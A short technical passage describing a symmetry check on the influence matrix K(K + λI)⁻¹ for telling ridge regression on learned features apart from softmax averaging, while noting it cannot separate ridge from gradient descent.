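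If the model runs ridge on learned features, the eigenvalues of XᵀX no longer predict the shrinkage, but an experimenter can run another check without knowing the features. The experimenter uses each example input in turn as the query and records how much the prediction at xᵢ changes when the answer yⱼ rises by 1. For ridge on any fixed features, these effects form the matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹, where K holds the dot products between the examples' features. This matrix is symmetric, so yⱼ affects the prediction at xᵢ as much as yᵢ affects the prediction at xⱼ. Softmax averaging of the answers generally breaks this symmetry when the inputs are irregularly spaced, because the weights for each query must add up to one. Gradient descent from zero on the same features preserves the symmetry, so the check can support regression on learned features but can't distinguish ridge from gradient descent.
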